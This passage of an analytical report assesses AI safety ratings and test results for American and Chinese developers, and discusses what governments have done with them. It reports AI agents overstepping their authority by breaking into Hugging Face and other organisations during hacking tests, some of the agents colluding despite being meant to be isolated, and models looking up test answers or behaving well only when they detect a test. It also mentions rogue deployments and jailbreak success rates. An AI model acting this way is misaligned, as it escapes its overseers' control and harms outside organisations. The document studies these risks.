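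The evidence on military use is harder to defend as even-handed. The information about Western companies comes largely from their own announcements and government contracts, while much of the information about the Chinese companies consists of American accusations. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to Z.ai in January 2025, saying that it advanced China's military modernisation. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis. A White House memo accused Alibaba of helping Chinese military operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims "completely false", and the Financial Times, which reported the memo, couldn't verify them.

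The institute warns reviewers that some of this evidence is contested. According to its summary, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, so the accusations may not have affected the Chinese grades. A Chinese official could still reasonably object to a safety rating that uses one government's claims about a rival's companies as evidence, particularly if that government then used the rating to judge those companies.

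Yi Zeng's presence on the panel may reassure some Chinese readers. He is a professor at Renmin University of China, and the December 2025 edition also lists him as a member of China's national committee on AI governance. But he is one of seven reviewers, and his grades are confidential. Officials in Beijing and Washington therefore can't find out whether he thought DeepSeek deserved its F, or whether he was more lenient towards Chinese companies than his colleagues were.

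## Scores from testing models, including by Chinese evaluators

DeepSeek has tested its own models for "frontier risks", according to an unnamed source cited in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025). A foreign government can't make DeepSeek hand over the unpublished results, but it can download DeepSeek's models and test them itself.

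Test scores measure how a released model behaves in use. Testers don't need the company to answer a survey or publish a policy, and a sceptical government can repeat their work. For example, an official who doubts that a model refuses to help with nerve agents can have her staff test it, whereas if she doubts SaferAI's reading of a safety framework, she can only reread the passage and argue about it.

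### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The platform covers developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax in China. SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute don't rate Tencent or MiniMax.

Some of Concordia's benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. CyBench, for example, consists of hacking exercises, and BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. Others measure safeguards, such as whether the model refuses harmful questions. Concordia combines each model's Capability Score and Safety Score into a Risk Index, which goes up when the model becomes more capable and down when its safeguards improve.

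The most capable model needn't have the highest index, as a simplified calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5 shows. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, where the human score is about 79. Suppose this were its only biological capability test and its safeguards scored an invented 85 out of 100. The simplest way to combine the two scores is to multiply capability by the share of protection the model lacks, which gives 71.5 × 0.15, or about 11. A weaker model with a capability of 60 and safeguards of 30 would get 60 × 0.70, or 42. Concordia uses more tests and may combine the scores differently.

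If GPT-5's successor scored 90 with the same safeguards, its index would rise by about a quarter. Concordia found a similar pattern. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

A low index can also be misleading. In the same example, a model with a capability of 20 and safeguards of 46 would also get an index of about 11. Its safeguards are weak but it can't yet do much harm, and its successor might be dangerous. Concordia therefore also lists the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In this example, GPT-5 would be listed because it is the most capable of the three, so being listed isn't necessarily a criticism.

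### Two years of Concordia's results

Concordia's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index of any model had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The index stayed low in all four areas for the GPT and Claude families. It rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biological risks.

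The table shows how many models did well and badly on five tests of safeguards and honesty. Higher scores are better.

| Test | What it measures | Models above 80 | Models at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biological requests | 40% | 35% below 50 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biological requests | 15% | 35% below 20 |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemical requests | 30% | 25% below 40 |
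| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% | 20% below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models | 30% below 50 |

Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject. Concordia uses honesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Honesty is an indirect measure, since a model could answer honestly and still do things its users hadn't authorised.

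In the first report, the cyberattack, biological and chemical risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. These Chinese models were presumably becoming more capable, so their safeguards had probably improved.

Concordia found that models with published weights were generally about as capable and as safe as private ones, though they scored notably lower on biological risks. The comparison covers the models as released, but anyone who downloads the weights can train a model to stop refusing. In the simplified calculation, that would raise the weaker model's index from 42 to 60, so a foreign government should probably give an open model less credit for its refusals.

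Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that misuse safeguards improved in the first quarter of 2026 but safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of its platform in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. If version 2.0 uses different tests or weights, part of that rise may come from the new method. An official would want to see older models rescored with version 2.0 before relying on the figure.

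### Who the testers answer to

Concordia works with institutions close to the Chinese state, though it isn't a government body. It wrote a risk management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and launched version 2.0 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which President Xi attended that year. When it announced the platform, it did not name the funders.

Even so, its first report rated two American model families safest. A tester trying to please Beijing would have had little reason to invent this result, so an American official can trust it more than she could have trusted praise for Qwen. She can also compare it with American tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the center's risk index.

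Some American testers have commercial ties instead. Gray Swan (2026), a security company in Pittsburgh, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. It pays for these tests itself, decides what to publish, and has a public conflict-of-interest policy. But it also runs private evaluations for AI labs, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose safety framework SaferAI rates. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. If either company is a Gray Swan customer, a foreign government might want to repeat the test.

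### CAICT's certificates

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which published the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, also tests models. It belongs to the industry ministry, so it isn't independent of the state. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects to do badly can presumably choose not to register, so a certificate is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

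CAICT has been willing to publish bad results. In 2025 it tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives the details. When CAICT tested whether non-experts could get the models to write attack code, 32.7% of attempts produced working code, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

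The ministry would presumably prefer to present Chinese models as safe, so these figures are more believable. But CAICT withheld the names behind most of its results. Nine of the models were Alibaba's, four were Z.ai's and two were DeepSeek's, but a foreign government can't tell which developer made the two high-risk ones. The results are useful evidence that Chinese coding models had a problem in 2025, but they don't help much in judging a particular developer.

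CAICT also measures some things that a foreign government may not care about. It acknowledges that Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks. CAICT and Ant Group, a payments company in which Alibaba owns a large stake, found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk. A model that avoids topics the Chinese authorities dislike could do well on such a test and still explain how to make a pathogen.

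CAICT's interests seem to be widening to include loss of control. In November 2025 it gave the risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term. Eleven months later, Xinhua published *AI越界警示* (2026), a warning about AI overstepping its limits. In it, Hu Naying, a safety official at CAICT, wrote that CAICT had run tests to replicate such behaviour after companies reported it. In the tests, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. She didn't name the models. She called for more independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and for new tests whenever a model gets a major update, new tools or wider permissions.

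China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory decides in advance what result would be alarming. Stein-Perlman complained that companies usually don't do this. The framework the lab wrote with Concordia sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risk that nobody should accept. A model below the yellow line is suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. A model that crosses it needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development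 or deployment until the risk is low enough.

The researchers draw these lines by describing how a disaster could happen. They consider where a model is used, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. This is more informative than an average test score, because the same ability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

The laboratory's safety researchers list the framework, a technical report that applies it, and a newer safety report called F1.5 on AI45Lab's *Publications* page. The technical report covers seven areas, including persuasion, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It found that no model had crossed a red line, or even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

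The finding on cyberattacks may not have stayed true for long. Researchers at the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions also built PACEbench, which tests whether models can break into realistic computer networks. None of the seven models they tested got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models didn't yet pose a significant threat. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so a government still relying on the earlier result would have been badly out of date. The laboratory has since added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench.

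The laboratory is state-backed and trains its own InternLM models, so it isn't independent of government or developers. It also shares a framework with Concordia, so when the two agree, an official doesn't have two fully separate opinions.

### Leaked answers and repeated attacks

Publishing a test lets other people repeat it, but it also lets developers train their models on the questions, either deliberately or by collecting them with other data from the internet. A tester can prevent this by keeping the questions secret, but then a foreign government has to trust the tester. Models with internet access can also look up the answers during a test, and Xinhua published Hu's report that some had done this instead of solving the problems.

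At a Beijing seminar in July 2026, Pan Jianfeng of the Chinese security company 360 Group called for a unified international system of benchmarks and mutual recognition of results, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident*. Such a system would make models easier to compare across borders, but if the test questions leaked, the scores would become less reliable in every country that used them.

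Scores also become less informative as they approach the maximum. The top score on one of Concordia's tests of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, so even a much more dangerous model could score only 8.3 points higher. Models score almost the same on a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, so the test can't show which is the most dangerous.

A high refusal rate may overstate how well a model resists attack, because attackers can keep trying. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance. A tester who tried each attack only once would then record a refusal rate of about 93%.

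Most benchmark rankings are what the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls relative capability assessments, which compare a new model with models already tested. These comparisons can show which model is riskier without showing whether either is dangerous, and they work only if evaluators test both models the same way. Meta's hacking tests showed that letting a model use tools and reason step by step can turn a very low score into a perfect one.

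Hu points out that testers sometimes switch off the public product's safeguards, so their results don't directly measure the risk of everyday use. These results may be a better guide to what an employee, or someone who stole the model, could do with it.

Test scores are less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested. This probably affects honesty and loss-of-control scores most, because a deceptive model could behave well only when it detects a test. A foreign government could therefore run such a test repeatedly and get the same wrong result.

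### A safe model and a competent company

A company can make a well-behaved model and still be bad at managing risk. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded a score of 0.79 for Alibaba's Qwen3 on AIR-Bench, the refusal test, the third best of eight companies' models. xAI's Grok 4 came last with 0.40. In the company grades the institute published the next month, xAI was fourth and Alibaba was last. The rankings can differ because AIR-Bench tests a model's answers, while the grades also cover matters such as governance and planning.

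Some of the incidents that prompted Hu's article involved mistakes by testers. She lists misconfigured test environments among the causes of unauthorised access to real systems, and warns that writing "no internet access" in a prompt is no substitute for disconnecting the network. A foreign government that tests the finished model in its own laboratory won't find out whether the developer made this mistake.

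It also cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. METR could not have concluded this from public models alone.

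A model's answers also don't show how well its developer protects the weights. If thieves stole the weights and trained the model to stop refusing, even excellent refusal scores would no longer apply to their copy.

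## Whether the ratings agree with each other and with events

SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute all rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If three raters who work differently put these companies in the same order, an official could trust that order more than any single rating. The table gives each company's scores and its rank among the five.

| Company | SaferAI, March 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | FLI index, Dec. 2025 | FLI index, July 2026 |
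|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 1.10 (5th) | 1.32 (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (5th) |

Everyone puts Anthropic first, and xAI is last or next to last. The raters disagree most about Meta and Google DeepMind.

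### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI rates Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's AI Lab Watch score as 20% and attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. Other raters also count factors such as safety research, for which AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 56% and Meta 28%.

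Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's framework is more explicit than Google DeepMind's about how a disaster could happen. It describes scenarios for each outcome Meta wants to prevent, such as an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. Meta scored 41% for this, the highest of the twelve companies. It is also the only company that promises to look for new kinds of risk after releasing a model. Google DeepMind gives itself more discretion. For example, it writes that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

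SaferAI treats that phrase inconsistently. The paper quotes it as an example of vague wording, but also quotes the same sentence to justify giving Google DeepMind 75% for checking that its protections still work. That is the highest score on that criterion, compared with 50% for Meta.

SaferAI's narrower focus on frameworks can't fully explain the disagreement. If it did, others grading frameworks alone would also put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's panel grades frameworks as a separate domain, using SaferAI's four headings. In December 2025, before either company had issued its 2026 framework, the panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+.

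The Future of Life Institute said Meta had set its trigger for protective measures too high and hadn't made clear who decides. Stelling and colleagues similarly noted that Meta adds newly discovered risks to its assessments only if a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so it may miss less extreme dangers. They still gave Meta 75% on the relevant criterion, because SaferAI mainly scores whether a framework contains a provision. The institute's panel could also consider whether the provision would work.

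### How much five companies can show

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it for five companies, we take the difference between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. We then multiply the total by 6, divide by 120, and subtract the result from 1.

Between SaferAI's order and the institute's December 2025 order, Meta moves two places, and Google DeepMind and xAI move one each. The squares of these moves add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Between SaferAI's order and the institute's July 2026 order, only Meta and Google DeepMind move, by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The correlation between SaferAI's order and AI Lab Watch's is also 0.7.

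The rise from 0.7 to 0.9 is weak evidence of growing agreement. SaferAI's scores are the same in both calculations, and the correlation rose only because Meta and xAI swapped places in the institute's index. The two companies were only 0.07 points apart in December, so a slightly higher score for Meta would have made the correlation 0.9 then.

A correlation of 0.9 across five companies is only slightly higher than we'd expect from two raters who agree only on the best and worst company. If one of them shuffled the other three at random, their correlation would be 0.8 on average and never below 0.6. Someone who had only read the news might guess that Anthropic comes first and xAI last, so this comparison is more realistic than one with a rater who picks one of the 120 possible orders at random. That rater would have about a 12% chance of reaching a correlation of at least 0.7 with SaferAI,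 and about a 4% chance of reaching 0.9.

Even Anthropic's first place is uncertain. SaferAI's table gives OpenAI 35% for governance, but the discussion later in the same paper gives 39%. If 39% is right, OpenAI's scores on the four dimensions average 34.25%, the same as Anthropic's.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have faced a similar problem for longer, because firms that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters' scores for 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. One reason is that creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability that a borrower will default, while people disagree about what good ESG performance is.

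These correlations compare scores rather than rankings. Calculated the same way, SaferAI's correlation with the institute's index is 0.83 for December 2025 and 0.87 for July 2026, and its correlation with AI Lab Watch is 0.72. AI safety raters therefore seem to agree more than ESG raters do, but one unusual company can greatly change a correlation based on five companies, while it would hardly affect a correlation based on 924.

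Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: the raters cover different things. For example, one counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- Measurement: the raters cover the same thing but use different evidence. One might judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, another by how many sue.
- Weights: the raters disagree about how much each thing matters.

To separate the sources of disagreement, the researchers sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each rater combined the categories into an overall score. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

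Weights also seem to matter little for AI safety ratings. Equal weights would barely change AI Lab Watch's ranking, and dropping existential safety would leave the institute's top four in the same order.

The raters differ in scope. SaferAI doesn't score published research, which is 14% of AI Lab Watch's score, and only the institute grades military use. A rater with a very different scope can reach a very different result. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates how open companies are about their models and development methods. Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's second place in the institute's index, because a company can keep a model's size secret and still test it carefully.

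Disagreements over measurement are more troubling. All three raters try to judge how openly a company discusses risk, but an official who wants to know whether xAI or Google DeepMind is more open gets opposite answers depending on the rater. SaferAI gave xAI 75% and Google DeepMind 25% for promising to publish their risk assessments. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information about risks. But in July 2026 the institute gave xAI a D and Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing. Some of this difference comes from scope, since the institute's grade also covers matters such as voluntary codes and positions on AI laws.

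An official who dislikes a rater's weights can often recalculate the scores with her own, but if she doubts how the rater measured openness, she has to go back to the documents herself.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a rater that gave a company a high score in one category was more likely to score it highly in the others. This explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The institute's panel may have the same tendency, since Anthropic had the best score in every domain in December 2025 and led five of the six in July 2026. Anthropic may instead do better at almost everything, although on SaferAI's narrower criteria it came behind OpenAI on risk identification and behind both OpenAI and Meta on risk analysis.

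Berg and colleagues could estimate how each rater combined dozens of categories because they had data on hundreds of companies. Nobody can do the same for AI safety ratings yet, because with only five companies, countless different rules would fit the scores equally well.

### Shared evidence

The AI safety raters are not independent of each other, so their agreement gives an official less reason to believe a result than agreement among independent raters would. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI supplied both the indicators and the evidence for its framework ratings, though the institute's own reviewers did all the grading. For existential safety, the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and added newer papers and companies missing from it. SaferAI's paper cites AI Lab Watch for the claim that Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

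To estimate how much this sharing affects the order, we can remove both domains from the July 2026 index. Across the other four domains, Anthropic would average at least 2.8, OpenAI between 2.3 and 2.5, Google DeepMind between 2.1 and 2.3, Meta at most 1.6, and xAI at most 0.7. The order doesn't change, so SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's contributions can't be the main reason the institute's order resembles theirs.

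However, all three raters also share a more basic source, the companies' own publications, so a company that documents its work well will probably do well with all of them.

### Weakened promises to pause

Even independent raters could all be wrong, so it helps to compare their ratings with later events. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores are informative, especially about stock returns, even though raters disagree. AI safety raters have no daily price to compare their scores with, but they can check whether companies keep their promises.

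In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally from its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it published extensive reasons for the change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. The earlier version already had a partial exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had already created the risk and Anthropic would therefore add little to it.

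The institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments. The table shows how the panel's grades for the four companies' frameworks changed.

| Company | Framework grade, Dec. 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Axios led its report on the July edition with the retreat from safety commitments, but someone who looked only at these grades would think two of the four frameworks had improved.

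The panel may have had good reasons for this. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed thresholds and its provisions for outside review, and Meta's for its work on how threats could develop. Pausing is only one part of a framework, and improvements elsewhere can outweigh a weaker promise to pause. The change in Anthropic's grade may also be tiny, because a C+ and a B- can be only 0.01 points apart. But a government that mainly wants to know whether a foreign company would stop in an emergency can't learn that from the grade.

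SaferAI's March 2026 paper assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so Anthropic's score could not have changed in response. The paper does show how SaferAI responds when a company weakens its framework. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. In a later version, it wrote only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also added a provision that let it justify a release by arguing that the model would add little to the risk from competitors' models. SaferAI lowered its scores on the affected criteria, but Google DeepMind's overall score was 20% in both July 2025 and March 2026, presumably because it gained points elsewhere.

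The companies have since spoken more favourably about pausing. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But they would do so only if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. They did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

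The institute lists as one of OpenAI's achievements its call for global institutions that could slow AI development. That is fair, since such institutions might be useful, but a company gives up little by calling for a joint pause until others agree to it. A company that promised to pause alone could lose its lead.

### Grok 4 and the missing model card

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without the promised model card makes a simpler test than the pause pledges, because anyone could see that the card was missing.

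The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) states that the panel finished scoring in early July and didn't take the release of Grok 4 into account. In the December edition, xAI's overall score was only 0.06 points lower, and it still ranked fourth. The institute asked xAI to allow more testing before its next release than it had for Grok 4. But it also credited xAI for publishing its framework and sharing more about its risk assessments, which may have offset much of the damage to its score.

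AI Lab Watch gave xAI 1% for risk assessment in July 2025, which fits a company that releases a model without publishing its tests. An official could tell from the scorecard that xAI was doing little, but not whether things were getting worse, because a score of 1% can't fall much further.

SaferAI's overall score for xAI fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16% in March 2026. Between those dates, xAI weakened the wording of its framework. In February 2025 it had committed to let outside testers attack its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations. By August it said only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it had dropped the commitment to outside testing. The missing card can't have lowered the score directly, because SaferAI scores only the framework.

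SaferAI still gave xAI 75% for promising to tell the public about risks, and no company scored higher. But a foreign government that wants to know whether xAI will publish its next test results should give more weight to what happened with Grok 4 than to this score.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The institute's July 2026 index ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Within weeks, both companies had linked their AI agents to break-ins at other organisations.

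From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

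The panel couldn't have known about either case when it ranked the companies. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic didn't disclose its incidents until eight weeks later. The two cases might suggest that the index put the companies in the wrong order, but it made no mistake about facts that were public at the time. Anthropic's case does show that a panel can grade a company while a serious incident is still unknown to everyone outside it, and perhaps to the company too.

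Better-rated companies may also have more reported break-ins for reasons unrelated to poor safety. Their models are more capable, so an agent that escapes a test is more likely to attack something successfully. These companies run more tests of dangerous abilities, and each hacking test is another chance for something to go wrong. They may also look harder for incidents and report more of those they find.

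Suppose one company runs 1,000 hacking tests and its agents escape in three of them (0.3%). It finds and reports every escape, so the public hears of all three. A second company runs 50 tests and its agents escape in one (2%). If it has a 20% chance of finding and reporting an escape, the public will probably hear of none. The second company's tests are nearly seven times as likely to end in an escape, but its public record looks better.

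However, these points don't show that the ratings are right. OpenAI's openness was not entirely voluntary, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Low-rated companies also sometimes disclose incidents, as Alibaba did with its ROME agent. We don't know how many incidents any company has kept secret.

The panel's written comments were more useful than its grades here. Reviewers had warned that companies weren't examining the risks of their internal use of models closely enough. The institute told OpenAI to assess those risks before letting its staff use a model widely. Existential safety, the domain that covers companies' internal monitoring and control of their models, also had the lowest grades. An official who read this would have had some reason to expect trouble inside even the best-rated companies.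 But she couldn't have predicted which company would have the first serious incident, because Anthropic and OpenAI had the same grade.

None of the institute's 37 indicators directly covers whether a company can keep a hacking test cut off from the internet. A company could therefore score well on the index while running such tests carelessly.

### What a fair test would need

To test the ratings fairly, researchers would need incident reports from every rated company, using the same definition of an incident. Companies would have to report near misses and confirm when they had none, because silence could mean either good safety or poor detection. Each report would give the dates the incident happened, the company discovered it and the company first told anyone else.

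Researchers would also need to know how often something could have gone wrong. If companies reported how many hours their agents ran, how capable the agents were and what systems they could reach, researchers could compare break-ins per thousand hours among agents of similar ability. Some of the evidence would have to come from outside the companies, such as from victims' records or audits, because companies can't report incidents they miss.

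To test whether the ratings predict incidents, researchers should record the scores first and count only incidents that happen afterwards. Since 2026 the institute has graded how companies handle major incidents, so its grade for current harms partly depends on past events. xAI's F in that domain fits the scandal over Grok's images because the reviewers already knew about the scandal.

They would also need more companies. With five, only a correlation of 0.9 or higher has less than a 5% chance of arising from a random order. With nine, the number in the July 2026 index, about 0.6 is enough. Several years of results would also help, though the companies and the rating methods would change over that time.

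Researchers could start sooner with smaller events that are easy to observe. For every major release, they could record whether the company published the model card it had promised, whether outsiders finished testing the model before the release, and whether the company announced any changes to its framework before or after it. The leading companies release new models several times a year, so these records would grow much faster than a list of break-ins. Researchers could use them to check whether a high score for promises predicts that a company keeps them, though not whether the company can prevent a disaster.

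## What governments have done with the ratings

Governments could use the ratings without waiting for such research. A legislator might quote a grade in a hearing without committing anyone to anything. A ministry might cite a rating as evidence for a policy, refuse to buy from companies below a certain grade, or raise a poor score with the company's home government. An international report contains one probable example of the weakest use, a citation. In several decisions where a rating might have mattered more, governments relied on their own tests, national security powers, or information that companies had to give them.

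### A citation in the International AI Safety Report

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*. The list includes China, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but not the United States. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues mention a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They probably mean the scores Wang and colleagues gave sixteen companies for their promises to the White House. Bengio and colleagues conclude only that companies are likely to differ in how well they keep such promises, and they don't say which companies did well.

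This is a long way from a government endorsing a rating. Independent writers control the text, and the report doesn't recommend policies.

The same chapter says that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks "remain limited", because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and there are no standardised audits. The ratings don't fill this gap, because SaferAI scores the promises a company makes in its framework, and the Future of Life Institute generally has to rely on the company's own account of whether it keeps them.

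The raters may influence governments more through their staff and reviewers than through their scores. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who co-wrote its ratings paper, was one of the report's chapter leads. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group, and Stuart Russell, who grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, was a senior adviser. According to the institute, its other reviewers include Robert Trager, who regularly advises government leaders; Yi Zeng, who serves on a United Nations advisory body on AI; and David Krueger, who was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute.

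Because of this overlap, the report also isn't fully independent confirmation of the ratings. For example, Bengio and colleagues observe, as SaferAI does, that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. The criticism is correct, but an official who finds it in both documents should remember that some of the same people worked on both.

### Decisions made on other grounds

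Anthropic has come first in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, but this doesn't seem to have helped it much with the American government. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. The company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the institute.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards. Within days the Commerce Department, citing national security, issued an export-control directive ordering the company to suspend it. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The institute doesn't mention ratings in its account of these decisions.

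A rating would probably have been little use in either case. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the customer could use the model, and a better safety grade wouldn't have settled that. The Commerce Department was deciding on a particular model, whereas the index grades companies. A company can have good policies and still release a model that a government considers too dangerous to export.

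A minimum grade for government suppliers would be a much stronger use of the ratings, but small differences in score could then decide which companies qualify. A ministry that bought only from companies with at least a C+ in the index would have accepted OpenAI in December 2025 and excluded it in July 2026, after its score fell by 0.03 points. To explain the exclusion, the ministry could have pointed to the reviewers' general comments, but it couldn't have said which reviewers had lowered their grades, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

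### What companies must tell governments

After the July index came out, Axios reported that the companies' voluntary safety system seemed to be weakening before governments had a lasting alternative. Governments have begun to build one, mostly by requiring companies to describe how they manage risk.

By signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, companies with the most advanced models agree to test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. Mistral was one of them. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral a failing grade on safety frameworks, partly because the company hadn't published one. The EU AI Office may know more about Mistral's policies than the institute does, if Mistral has a model advanced enough for the safety rules to apply. Other governments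 can't tell from the institute's index whether Mistral has no policy or just hasn't published one.

California's SB 53 fines companies that violate their own frameworks, which could discourage firm promises, because a company that commits to very little has less to violate. SaferAI's ratings reward firm wording, so they could complement the law by offsetting this effect. But companies would have to care about their scores almost as much as about fines, and there is little evidence that they do.

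Neither the law nor the rating can work well unless somebody checks what happens inside the company. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and California is creating a registry of AI auditors. An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a company had run the tests it promised, which an outside rater usually can't. How useful the audit was to a foreign government would depend on how much of it became public and whether that government trusted the auditor.

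South Korea has also passed an AI law, which sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws will affect companies' practices or the risks. The laws do seem to have affected what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that five American companies published and updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

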